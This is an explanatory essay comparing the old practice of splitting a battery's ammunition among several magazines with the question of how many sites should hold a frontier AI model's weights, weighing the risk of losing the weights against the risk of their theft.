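# Artillery magazines and model weights: does dispersing the stock protect it?

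## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

An artillery battery is a group of guns that fight together and draw on a common supply of ammunition. A magazine is a place where that ammunition, or the powder for it, is stored. It can be anything from a permanent depot to a pit behind the guns. Gunners have long divided a battery's ammunition among several magazines so that a single hit or accident could not stop every gun from firing.

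A company that develops a frontier AI model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) faces a similar decision. It has to choose how many sites will hold the model's weights, the very large file of numbers at the core of its product. One site is easier to guard, but several look safer against fire, flood or sabotage. Whether the gunners' rule settles this choice depends on how closely weights resemble shells, and in some respects the two are very different.

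Customer demand and inspection already affect how many sites hold a model's weights, though neither has much to do with whether the file would survive a disaster, which is what the gunners cared about. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that use them, describes commercial models running on rented chips, in shared data centres and across distant regions, because serving customers at scale requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues instead for keeping the weights at a small number of physical locations, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few more, because an inspector who wants to monitor the use of a model has to monitor every running instance of it.

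### Ready ammunition

Ready ammunition is the part of a battery's stock that the crew keeps close to the guns for immediate use. In the days of horse-drawn guns, it travelled in unarmoured wagons, where enemy fire or a malfunctioning weapon could easily set it off. A crew setting up a battery would therefore move it into a pit or natural dip, or pile sandbags or earth around it. Its closeness to the guns also exposes it to enemy fire aimed at them. Model weights have a rough counterpart to the distinction between depot and ready ammunition, but understanding it takes some knowledge of what weights are and how a computer uses them.

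### What weights are

Modern AI models are neural networks. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The developer then saves the final weights to a file. Anyone who has that file, suitable chips and software that reproduces the network's layout (its architecture) can run the model without the training data or the machines used to train it.

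The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish either figure, so a model with public weights makes a better example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual word for the learned numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a common precision, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained this model to work with much less precise 4-bit numbers, which reduces the total to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Part of the gap presumably comes from sections of the network that aren't compressed; SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, lists several.

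In its study of weight security, the research organisation RAND (2024) counted the large size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, because unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to notice or block than copying a short document. This is true of a monitored network link but less true when someone has physical access, since 1.56 terabytes fits on one portable drive.

A developer's stock also changes over time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with much further training, so it is another file of trillions of numbers. The file stays fixed between such updates, and *CloakLM* notes that the weights behind a commercial service remain unchanged across millions of requests. Weights are therefore not used up the way shells are, although answering a question does use electricity and chip time.

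### What they cost to make and to keep

Making the file is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and largest stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive single training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These are outside estimates with wide margins of error, but nobody seriously disputes the order of magnitude.

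A developer that lost its model weights in a fire but kept the code, the data and the lessons of its experiments would have to pay for something like the final training run again, and wait for it to finish. That would be a serious loss, but a good deal smaller than having to start from nothing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12% of research computing spending. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of the entire investment in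 computing, data and engineering. That is about right for a thief, who gets the benefit of all that work at once, but it overstates what the owner loses if only the weights are destroyed. If the same fire destroyed the code and data too, the loss would be much closer to the whole investment.

Storing the file costs almost nothing by comparison. At $25 per terabyte per month, a round figure for ordinary cloud storage, the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3 would cost $140 a month, or $1,680 a year. OpenAI's $500 million would cover nearly 300,000 years of storage. Even at a hundred times this price, disk space would be no reason to hold fewer copies, where a copy means a complete set of the weights. A developer would spend most of the money on guards, vetted staff and hardened buildings, and those costs rise with every site.

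### What it takes to run a model

A trained model's weights can be stored on a disk, but they must be loaded into the memory of fast chips before the model can respond to a request. Running the model this way is called inference. According to RAND, someone who had stolen the weights would need only two more things, the computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

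Inference on a frontier model takes far more than a desktop machine, despite that figure. The per-word figure is low because one large installation serves a great many users, and the installation has to exist first. Kimi K3's network, for example, contains 896 specialised blocks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for any one token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (under 4%) are active at a given moment. But the next token may need a different 16, so in practice the operator keeps all the experts in fast memory. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that do this work) for serving the model. Smaller set-ups are presumably possible, since the model's page also lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible.

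Such hardware is expensive, but a developer does not have to own it. When Willison wrote about the release of the Kimi K3 weights in July 2026, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Anyone who holds a set of weights, rightfully or not, therefore needs either a great deal of hardware to run the model or someone willing to rent it to them.

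Weights loaded on chips in the data centres that serve customers are like ready ammunition, the shells kept beside the guns. They can be used immediately, but being in use also exposes them. A backup on disk in a locked room is more like the depot. A developer deciding how many sites should hold the weights is deciding about both kinds of copy, and the best number may differ between them.

### Three things an owner can lose

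Security engineers distinguish three properties of a stored item, and the distinction matters here because artillery shells and model weights lose these properties in different ways.

Availability means the owner can get and use the thing when they need it. If a fire destroys the only data centre that holds a model's weights, the developer has lost availability, but nobody else has obtained the weights.

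Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or take something. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. It cites press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. After its model leaked, Meta could still run it from its own file, but could no longer control who else ran it.

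Integrity means that nothing has altered or corrupted the thing. Suppose an insider changes a small fraction of the weights so that the model writes subtly insecure code for one customer. The file has the same length, loads normally and passes casual inspection. It is still available and may still be secret, but it is no longer the model the developer trained.

Most writing on weight security concerns confidentiality. RAND limits its study to theft, copying and imitation of weights, and mentions integrity and availability only as important matters outside its scope. *CloakLM* is also about theft. The gunners' rule is mainly about availability, the property this literature covers least. This gap could mean that the rule has something to add, or that people who work on weight security do not regard destruction as the main worry.

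### The argument from artillery

A brief web search found no source that compares storing weights with storing ammunition. The closest was *Weights Proliferation* (2026), a short page of notes on governing AI by controlling computing power, which contrasts weights with enriched uranium. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is physical, whereas weights are information that a holder can copy and transmit at no extra cost. *Weights Proliferation* concludes that nothing physical is left to control. That goes too far, because a model like Kimi K3 needs a lot of hardware to run. But shells are physical too, so the contrast is still a fair warning that lessons from storing them may not apply to weights.

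To see where the reasoning might break, it helps to write it out. The case for dividing a battery's ammunition rests on five premises:

1. *Each store holds only part of the stock.* With the shells split evenly among four magazines, an enemy who destroys or captures one of them has dealt with a quarter of the supply.
2. *Losing the stock is a greater danger than having it taken.* More magazines mean more places to guard, usually with fewer sentries at each. A commander accepts this because an explosion worries him more than a raid.
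3. *One event cannot reach every store.* The magazines stand far enough apart, or have enough earth between them, that a blast in one leaves the others intact.
4. *What survives can still be used.* The remaining shells fit the guns, the crews can get to them, and there are guns left to fire them.
5. *The survival of the stock is something to want.* For the battery's own side this hardly needs saying. The people it is shelling would disagree.

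The conclusion is that the owner should keep the stock in several stores.

If the third premise fails, additional magazines add nothing to the chance of survival, because they would all be destroyed together. If the fourth fails, the stock that survives is useless. Dividing the stock gives a thief more targets, but the first and second premises together make this acceptable, because each target holds little and theft is the smaller worry. The fifth premise is a judgement about whether anyone should want the stock preserved, while the other four concern whether dividing it will preserve it at an acceptable risk. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the conclusion.

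These premises are a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the practice, not taken from a gunnery manual, and a gunner might have emphasized different points. Most of them are too obvious to need stating for powder and shells, but none is obvious for weights, so each has to be checked separately. The rule applies to weights only to the extent that each premise holds for them.

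## How dividing ammunition protects a battery

The rule is at least as old as the eighteenth century. Papacino d'Antoni, in *A treatise on gun-powder, a treatise on fire-arms*, which a Captain Thomson translated from Italian, considered the powder magazines the most important and most hazardous of a fortress's stores. Once a siege began, he wanted the powder kept in several bomb-proof magazines some distance apart, so that an accident would not blow up the whole supply and the enemy could not find out how much there was.

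Dividing the powder among several magazines also helps keep the total secret. A deserter who has seen inside one magazine out of five cannot tell the besiegers how long the powder will last, and a garrison that is running short has good reason to hide the shortage. Division hides the total only because each magazine holds part of it, so storing several complete copies of a model's weights would not have the same effect.

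About two centuries later the advice had hardly changed. The US Army's *Ammunition Handbook* (FM 9-13, 1986) told soldiers who ran ammunition sites in the field to keep some of each type of ammunition in two or three widely separated areas where possible, so that losing one area would not mean losing the entire supply of any item. The army also thought that a site would be a less inviting target from the air if its stocks were far enough apart. If so, dispersal makes an attack less likely as well as limiting the damage.

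It matters that the rule applies to each type separately, because every shot from a heavy gun needs a projectile, a propelling charge, a fuze and a primer (the small device that lights the charge). If a site keeps all its projectiles in one area and all its fuzes in another, losing either store makes the other useless. The army's handbook therefore recommends keeping the components of complete rounds in the same storage unit when practical.

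The army ranked other concerns above dispersal, though. The handbook lists eleven things to look for in a site, in order of importance, starting with easy access for the units that draw ammunition from it and ending with enough room to spread the ammunition out.

Current doctrine assumes a more dangerous battlefield. According to the US Army's *Munitions Operations* (2023), commanders must expect ammunition sites to be priority targets in any type of conflict. When laying out a site, planners have to consider how the enemy could attack it, and units moving ammunition should think about dispersing and concealing their cargo and varying their vehicles, routes and timetables. The manual refers readers to other publications for the details of storage layout and emphasizes movement instead. The ammunition section that supports a combat brigade should avoid building up a surplus, so that it doesn't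 have to leave ammunition on the ground.

### An accident at Battery Cheves

At 11:05 a.m. on 15 September 1863, the magazine blew up at Battery Cheves, a Confederate battery on James Island, near Charleston, South Carolina. *Magazine Failures*, a page on the history website Civil War Field Fortifications, reports seven deaths: six men, four of them inside the magazine, and a lieutenant hit by a falling tree. Nobody could establish the cause for certain. The sergeant in charge of the magazine had carried a loaded shell inside to replace its five-second fuse, and people assumed that some accident had lit it.

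The explosion destroyed all the battery's powder, its primers and the other equipment the crews needed to work the guns. The battery could not fire again until it had replacements for all of this and a new magazine to store them in. The account mentions no damage to the guns.

A second magazine, far enough away and with its own powder, primers and tools, would probably have kept at least some of the guns in action. Powder alone would not have been enough, because the primers were gone too. The army's rule about keeping some of every type in each area reflects the same point, which bears on the argument's fourth premise, that what survives can still be used.

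This accident did not involve an enemy shell. According to Civil War Field Fortifications' *Performance Considerations in the Design and Construction of Powder Magazines*, engineers of the period piled earth over the chamber until it was thick enough to absorb the impact and explosion of incoming fire. But the earth could not protect the powder from a fuse burning inside. To guard against that kind of accident, a battery could make its crew more careful or keep part of the powder somewhere else.

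Powder could also be lost slowly. A different Battery Cheves, on an island in the Savannah River, had a magazine so low in the ground that the tide seeped through its floor. According to Civil War Field Fortifications, water got in twice and ruined 1,600 pounds of powder, enough for 160 shots from an 8-inch Columbiad, a heavy gun that used 10 pounds per shot. The garrison built a new magazine, but having two was not much help because the first let in water and the second was too small to supply the battery's seven guns.

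### The main store and the ammunition by the guns

Armies also divide their ammunition by distance from the front. In the US Army's 1986 scheme, a theatre storage area far to the rear held the reserve stocks. A corps storage area, closer to the fighting, normally held up to ten days' worth of ammunition, and a supply point in the corps forward area normally held about three days' worth. Closer still, a transfer point behind each brigade handled the heavy items that the troops used most. The ammunition farthest forward was with the guns. The forward sites were generally smaller, more temporary and easier for the enemy to reach than the rear ones.

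This arrangement exists mainly to get ammunition to the guns quickly, but it also divides the stock, so the effect of losing a store depends on which one is lost. If a shell hits the ready ammunition, a gun may stop firing within minutes, but it can start again as soon as a truck arrives from the rear. If an explosion destroys the main store, the guns can keep firing until they use up the ammunition beside them, but then they may be out of action for much longer.

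One pit beside the guns plus one depot is not as safe as two depots, because the pit can supply the guns only briefly if the depot is lost, and ammunition from the depot takes time to arrive if the pit is hit. A battery has to divide its ready ammunition between several small magazines or pits to survive a hit on it, and an army needs more than one depot to survive the loss of one.

Batteries usually keep a small amount of powder near the guns and the rest behind thicker walls. Storing it all beside the guns would avoid the problem of resupply, but it would leave too much powder in the open a few paces from the crews. A 10-inch Columbiad used 18 pounds of powder per shot, according to Civil War Field Fortifications. Four of them firing fifty times each in a day would use 3,600 pounds, and the engineers had to plan for several days.

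The US Army's 2023 manual applies the same compromise to vehicles. The companies that supply front-line battalions keep ready-made loads close behind them for emergencies, while routine resupply goes through vehicles further back.

### How one stack sets off the next

Separate magazines protect a stock only if an explosion in one does not spread to the others. Engineers call it sympathetic detonation when the explosion of one stack sets off another. The shock wave can do this directly, as can fragments that hit the second stack at high speed. Burning debris may also land on a neighbouring stack and set it off many minutes later.

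The naval depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, stored its ammunition in dozens of buildings. On 10 July 1926, lightning struck one of them and started a fire. According to Zehrt's *Development and Technical Bases of US Department of Defense Intermagazine Distances* (2026), the building's contents went up in two huge explosions about five minutes later. Over the next 25 minutes, fires set off large quantities of explosives in two more buildings, and smaller stocks kept burning and exploding for three days. The accident killed 21 people and destroyed about 200 buildings, 53 of which held ammunition or explosives. It was worse because some buildings held far more than usual, due to surplus from the First World War.

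Many of the depot's more than fifty stores were effectively one store, although they looked well divided on a map. Congress reacted in 1928 with a law that set minimum distances between magazines and created a permanent board of army and navy officers, whose duties included keeping stocks properly dispersed.

Modern spacing rules use a short formula:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance between two stores in feet, and W is the weight of explosive in pounds in the store that might blow up. K depends on what kind of stores they are and what stands between them. Since either store might explode, planners have to check the distance in both directions.

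The distance needed for the same degree of safety grows in proportion to a charge's linear dimensions, and therefore to the cube root of its weight. A charge twice as long, wide and high as another weighs eight times as much, and its blast produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance.

The US Department of Defense gives its current values of K in *DESR 6055.09* (2024), a safety regulation it last amended in November 2025. For two ordinary above-ground magazines with no barricade between them, K is 11. A magazine containing 1,000 pounds of explosive must then be 110 feet from the next one, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. For 8,000 pounds, which is eight times as much, the cube root is 20, so the distance only doubles, to 220 feet.

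A barricade is a bank or wall of earth that stops fragments flying low and fast. The US Army's 1986 handbook required it to be at least 3 feet wide at the top and a foot higher than the stack. It also required soldiers to check the soil for standard earth mounds for large rocks, which an explosion would turn into missiles. With a proper barricade, K falls from 11 to 6. It falls much further if both magazines are thickly covered with earth and stand side by side.

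| Arrangement | K | Distance for 1,000 lb | Distance for 8,000 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ground, no barricade | 11 | 110 ft | 220 ft |
| Above ground, with a barricade | 6 | 60 ft | 120 ft |
| Earth-covered, side by side | 1.25 | 12.5 ft | 25 ft |

Some danger remains at these distances. At K = 11, the US Department of Defense expects an explosion to nearly destroy ordinary buildings and seriously injure people. It also advises that a barricade would significantly reduce the risk of the explosion spreading, which implies that there is some risk without one. At K = 18, the department no longer expects one explosion to cause another directly, but a fire could still do so later. Barricades give limited protection against fire, because burning debris can come over the top. At Lake Denmark, fire carried the explosions from building to building.

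#### Evidence from full-scale tests

The numbers in the 1928 law came from a New Jersey statute and an older table for commercial explosives. As Zehrt explains, the law required 800 feet between magazines holding 250,000 pounds, or 400 feet with a barricade. The modern formula gives 693 and 378 feet. After the Second World War, with huge stocks about to return from overseas, the services blew up full magazines in Idaho to find out whether they could fit more into the land they already had.

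In a 1945 test, 250,000 pounds of explosives were detonated in an earth-covered magazine 185 feet from another. The second magazine suffered minor damage and its contents did not explode. A test the next year used 500,000 pounds at the same distance. The neighbouring magazine cracked in several places and its door bent by about seven-sixteenths of an inch, but the door still worked and the munitions inside were unharmed. This is strong evidence that a good covering of earth can protect a magazine as well as several hundred feet of open ground.

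In a later test, at China Lake, California, in 1971, an explosion forced in both doors of a magazine that faced the back of the exploding one and threw earth inside. The munitions in it were somewhat damaged but did not go off, and the safety board used the result to reduce the required distances. Rules from 1966 had included a warning that the spacing would stop explosions from spreading but might not prevent damage to the neighbouring magazine or its contents.

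A stock can therefore survive an explosion without being ready for use. The US Department of Defense gives an extreme example in open storage modules, which are groups of stacks with earth walls between them. At K = 1.1, the explosion of one stack should not set off the next, but it will throw the neighbouring munitions tens of metres and bury them, making them unusable until a long digging operation is over. At a K of about 2.5, the department expects the neighbouring munitions to be readily accessible. The shorter distance might be acceptable for a peacetime depot, but not for a battery in combat, which could not wait for the digging.

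#### Why larger stacks beat shorter gaps

The formula also helps explain some odd-sounding advice in the US Army's 1986 handbook. When a site is too small to spread ammunition out properly, the army prefers putting more in each stack to reducing the safety distances between stacks.

Storing 64,000 pounds of explosive without barricades takes half as much land in eight stacks as in sixty-four, even though larger stacks need longer gaps between them. If we ignore the size of the stacks themselves, each of sixty-four 1,000-pound stacks needs a square of ground about 110 feet on a side, for a total of about 774,000 square feet. Each of eight 8,000-pound stacks needs a square 220 feet on a side, for a total of about 387,000 square feet.

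Eight separate stores are better than sixty-four that are too close together. Each explosion now destroys an eighth of the stock instead of a sixty-fourth, but the loss should stop there. If the soldiers had squeezed all sixty-four stacks onto the smaller site, the gaps would have shrunk to about 78 feet, well short of the 110 the formula requires, and one explosion might have set off many of the other stacks.

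### What dividing does to the odds

Suppose a battery divides its ammunition equally among n magazines, and each magazine has the same chance p of being destroyed in a given period. Suppose also that the magazines are far enough apart for their losses to be independent, so that losing one doesn't change the chance of losing another. The value used here, p = 0.05, is invented for illustration.

Dividing the stock does not reduce the average loss. Each of n magazines holds 1/n of the stock and has a chance p of being destroyed, so it contributes p/n to the expected loss, and all n together contribute p. If p is 5%, the battery should expect to lose 5% of its ammunition whether it has one magazine or ten.

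Dividing the ammunition changes how the losses are distributed. The battery loses everything only if all n magazines are destroyed, which has probability p^n and becomes less likely as n increases. However, the chance of losing at least one magazine rises with n. All n survive with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Magazines | Expected loss | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least one |
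|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.000625% | 18.5% |

With four magazines, the chance of total loss is one in 160,000, but the chance of at least one explosion is almost one in five. Dividing the stock therefore replaces a rare disaster with more frequent, smaller explosions, which still cause damage and could kill seven people.

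#### How much the battery needs

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much ammunition the battery can do without. If any quarter of the stock will keep the guns going until resupply, four magazines are much safer than one. But if the battery needs at least three-quarters of its stock to hold its position, a single magazine fails it 5% of the time. Two magazines are worse, because losing either one leaves only half the stock, and that happens 9.75% of the time. With four, the battery can lose one magazine and still hold, so it fails only if it loses two or more, which happens about 1.4% of the time.

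If the battery needs every shell, any division makes things worse. Gunners are unlikely to be in this position, since they can usually fire more slowly when they run short, but with other kinds of stock, a part may be useless without the rest.

#### When the chances change

The calculation also assumes that dividing the stock does not change p, which could in fact rise or fall. Smaller and more scattered magazines may attract fewer attacks, as the army hoped in 1986, but they may also have thinner walls and fewer sentries. Suppose p rises from 5% to 8% for each of four magazines because the same number of guards has to cover them all. The expected loss rises to 8% of the stock, but the chance of losing everything is still only about one in 24,000. A commander could reasonably accept an extra 3% of the stock in expected losses to keep the risk of total loss that low.

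Independence matters more. Suppose four magazines are so close together that an explosion in any of them sets off the other three. If each has a 5% chance of starting an explosion, there is an 18.5% chance that the battery loses its whole supply, nearly four times the risk with a single magazine. Even if an explosion spreads to the others only about 27% of the time, the chance of total loss is still 5%, the same as with a single magazine, so the extra walls and sentries provide no protection against it.

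This comparison slightly understates the benefit of dividing the stock, because it assumes that a small magazine is as likely to explode as a large one. That is plausible for lightning but less so for careless handling, since people enter a small magazine less often. Still, the comparison shows how much the argument relies on its third premise, that one event cannot reach every store. Distance and earth can make this premise more or less true for ammunition, and engineers have tested how much of each they need. Data centres hundreds of miles apart are safe from each other's fires, but they can still fail together for reasons unrelated to distance.

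### What it costs to spread ammunition out

The US Army's 1986 handbook indicates the drawbacks of spreading ammunition out when it describes a compact alternative called modular storage. Soldiers put the ammunition in cells with earth walls between them, up to eight cells to a module. The army expected this to need less land, fewer roads and less transport within the site than the usual layouts, and to be easier to secure with the forces available.

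Modular storage can save a great deal of land. A full module holds 2 million pounds of explosive in eight cells of 250,000 pounds. At K = 11, eight such stacks in two rows of four would stand 693 feet apart and cover about 33 acres. At modular storage's K of 1.1, they would stand 69 feet apart and cover a third of an acre, before counting the stacks and the earth walls. Real modules are bigger because the walls are thick, but the saving is still substantial.

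The army nevertheless treated modular storage as a last resort. Units could use it only with a major command's approval, and only when they lacked the land or guards to keep the normal distances or when operations made those distances impossible. Fire or explosion could spread from cell to cell, and the compact site was more vulnerable to bombs and indirect artillery fire. It also took more engineering work to build. Even within a module, soldiers were to divide each type of munition among the available cells so that one explosion would not destroy all of it. The army evidently thought dispersal was usually worth the extra land and guards.

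Labour and transport limit how far a unit can divide its stock in the field. In the US Army's 2023 manual, the ammunition section of an infantry brigade has two teams, each with a chief and four handlers, so it can run transfer points in two places for a limited time. Armoured brigades and brigades with Stryker armoured vehicles have a third team for a third place. One of the infantry brigade's teams has a forklift that can lift 10,000 pounds and the other has one that can lift only 5,000, so when the teams separate, one site cannot handle the heaviest loads. The battalion that carries the brigade's supplies also has too few vehicles to keep large stockpiles if it moves often, and the army expects it to move often in a large war.

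Dividing the ammunition also makes it harder to guard. An ammunition section working outside the brigade's main support area may need extra security, and large storage areas or difficult terrain may also require reinforcements. These soldiers have to be taken from other duties. Ten sentries working eight-hour shifts can watch one magazine closely, but they can't keep even one person at each of four magazines around the clock, which would take twelve.

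More magazines also give an officer more chances to make a mistake. After Federal troops captured Fort Fisher in North Carolina, an officer assigned to post guards at the entrances to its shelters and magazines failed to notice the main magazine, according to Civil War Field Fortifications. Soldiers, reportedly drunk, wandered in and out in the dark, and the magazine exploded the next morning, probably because someone had brought in a candle or struck a match. A board of inquiry blamed the carelessness of unknown persons.

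## Dividing a stock and copying a file

The argument's first premise is that each magazine holds only part of the stock, so a battery that loses one of four can fire a quarter fewer shots. This isn't true of model weights, because a developer that keeps them at four sites normally keeps a complete copy at each, and running a copy doesn't use it up. If one site burns down, the developer loses the chips there, but the model can still do everything it could before. The developer can also replace the lost copy from a surviving one. Over a 10-gigabit network link, this would take about 75 minutes for the 5.6-terabyte version of Kimi K3.

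Extra copies of the weights only protect against loss; they don't increase what the developer can do. Forty more shells allow forty more shots, but a developer with ten copies on disk can't answer more questions than it could with one, because that number depends on how many chips are available to run the model.

Theft also works differently. Raiders who empty one of four magazines get a quarter of the shells, and the storeman will find them missing when he counts. Someone who copies the weights from one of four sites gets the entire model. The developer still has all four copies and may not notice the theft, because counting files won't reveal that somebody has read one.

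### Cutting the file into pieces

A developer could imitate the gunners more closely by cutting the file into four pieces and keeping one at each site. Like a battery that needs every shell, the developer would then need all four sites to survive, because a model missing a quarter of its weights would be badly damaged at best. If each site has a 5% chance of destruction, the chance of losing at least one is 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single site holding the whole file.

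A thief, on the other hand, would have to rob all four sites to get the complete model. Suppose each site has a chance q = 0.02 of being robbed over the same period (another invented figure). If the thefts are independent, the chance of all four is q^4, or about one in six million. Plain cutting therefore makes the secret safer but the stock less safe, whereas gunners divide their ammunition to protect the stock. Cryptographers have other ways to divide a secret that avoid some of this added risk to the stock.

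Even the protection against theft may be weaker than it seems. Many models, including Kimi K3, consist of separate experts, and RAND warns that stealing perhaps 25% of such a model's weights might be enough to obtain dangerous capabilities. It also advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. For a model stored at 16 bits, that reduces the amount of data to steal by three-quarters.

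Some of a developer's other secrets can be divided, as ammunition can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. This knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. The main protection the paper proposes is compartmentalisation, which means limiting who knows what and how many places hold a complete insight, so that one leak reveals only part of it. A team can work on one part of a training method without knowing the rest, but the finished weights contain the results of everyone's work in a single file.

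### Loss and theft with whole copies

Suppose a developer keeps a complete copy of the model at each of n sites. Each site loses its copy with probability p and suffers a theft with probability q, independently of the other sites. The developer loses the model only if every copy is lost, which has probability p^n, just as for a battery losing all its magazines. But a thief needs only one copy. The probability that no site suffers a theft is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that a thief gets the model is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

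| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 7.8% |
| 10 | almost zero | 18.3% |

Each new copy divides the chance of total loss by 20, so the second copy removes 95% of the original risk and the third removes nearly all of what is left. But every copy also raises the risk of theft by almost two percentage points, even the tenth, which barely improves the model's chance of survival. Two or three copies therefore give a developer almost all the available protection against loss, and further copies mainly increase the risk of theft.

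Dividing a stock of ammunition among more magazines doesn't change the share that a battery should expect to lose to raiders or explosions. But each whole copy of a model's weights gives thieves another complete model to steal. If each of n copies has a probability q of being stolen, the expected number of stolen copies is n × q. When q is 0.02, that number rises from 0.02 with one copy to 0.2 with ten.

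#### Replacing a lost copy

The calculation above overstates the risk of loss because it assumes that a developer does nothing after losing a copy. In practice, the developer would make another, and would lose the model only if something destroyed the remaining copies before the replacement was ready.

Suppose the period is a year and a replacement takes a week, mostly for approvals and finding a suitable site. With two copies, the chance of losing either during the year is about 10%. The chance of losing the survivor in the following week is about 0.05/52, or 0.1%. The chance of losing both is the product, roughly 0.01%, so two copies with prompt replacement are about as safe as three without it.

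Nothing similar reduces the risk of theft. A developer cannot take a stolen model back, so the risk accumulates for as long as the weights are worth stealing. With three copies and a 2% annual risk at each, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 26%, compared with under 10% for one copy. Later thefts would matter less because few models will stay at the frontier for five years, but a model that is no longer the best may still be dangerous.

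### Whether losing the weights is worse than having them stolen

The argument's second premise is that losing the stock is a greater danger than having it taken. Whether this is true of weights determines how many copies are worth having.

Let L be the harm from losing every copy and T the harm from a theft. Moving from n copies to n + 1 reduces the chance of total loss by p^n × (1 − p) and increases the chance of theft by q × (1 − q)^n. The extra copy is worthwhile, ignoring what it costs to store and guard, if

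L × p^n × (1 − p) > T × q × (1 − q)^n

With the invented figures and no replacement of lost copies, a second copy is worthwhile if losing the model would be at least 0.41 times as bad as having it stolen. A third is worthwhile only if the loss would be more than 8 times as bad, and a fourth only if it would be about 160 times as bad. Guarding every site ten times as well, so that q falls to a tenth of its value, justifies only about one more copy. It lowers the threshold for the third copy to 0.84 and the threshold for the fourth to 17.

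A developer that loses its weights but still has its code, data and experimental results needs roughly one more final training run to replace them. The expense and delay could ruin a small company, but they are limited, and most of the harm falls on the developer and its customers.

Theft has no such limit. In a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that thieves can remove the safety training a developer gives a model before release, and that the developer then has no control over who uses it or for what. Much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses might reasonably consider the two about equally bad, but a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably consider theft much worse. On that view, the second premise is false for the most capable models, and with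 q at 2% a government might object even to the second copy.

Thiergart, who co-leads a group that works on the highest level of security for AI developers, also gives a reason to worry more about destruction. A country that already has comparable models gains little by stealing another. But as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, she expects each side's incentive to sabotage the other to grow. A developer that loses even days or weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. If she is right, L could be far greater than the price of a training run. This is a forecast, however. Some of the sabotage she has in mind is also subtle damage to a model, which a developer could easily copy to every site.

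A developer that publishes its weights has little reason to worry about loss or theft. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model is pointless once it is publicly available, and after thousands of downloads no fire will destroy them all. Some people object to treating weights as dangerous goods at all. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium". He was praising a Stanford policy brief, which cited Meta's Llama 2 as a model that outsiders could modify and examine because its weights were widely available. Anyone who thinks theft does little harm can accept more copies, but a developer that keeps its weights secret presumably disagrees.

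### RAND's advice on copies

Most current discussion of weight security starts from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and insider-threat researchers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.

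RAND used these scores to define five security levels. It assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method that defence was meant to stop.

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
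| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scores are informed judgements rather than measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

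Starting at SL2, RAND calls on developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND considers this critical because many other protections depend on it. A security team can't encrypt, monitor or restrict access to a copy it doesn't know about. At SL2, developers must also either block unauthorised copies or regularly search their networks for them.

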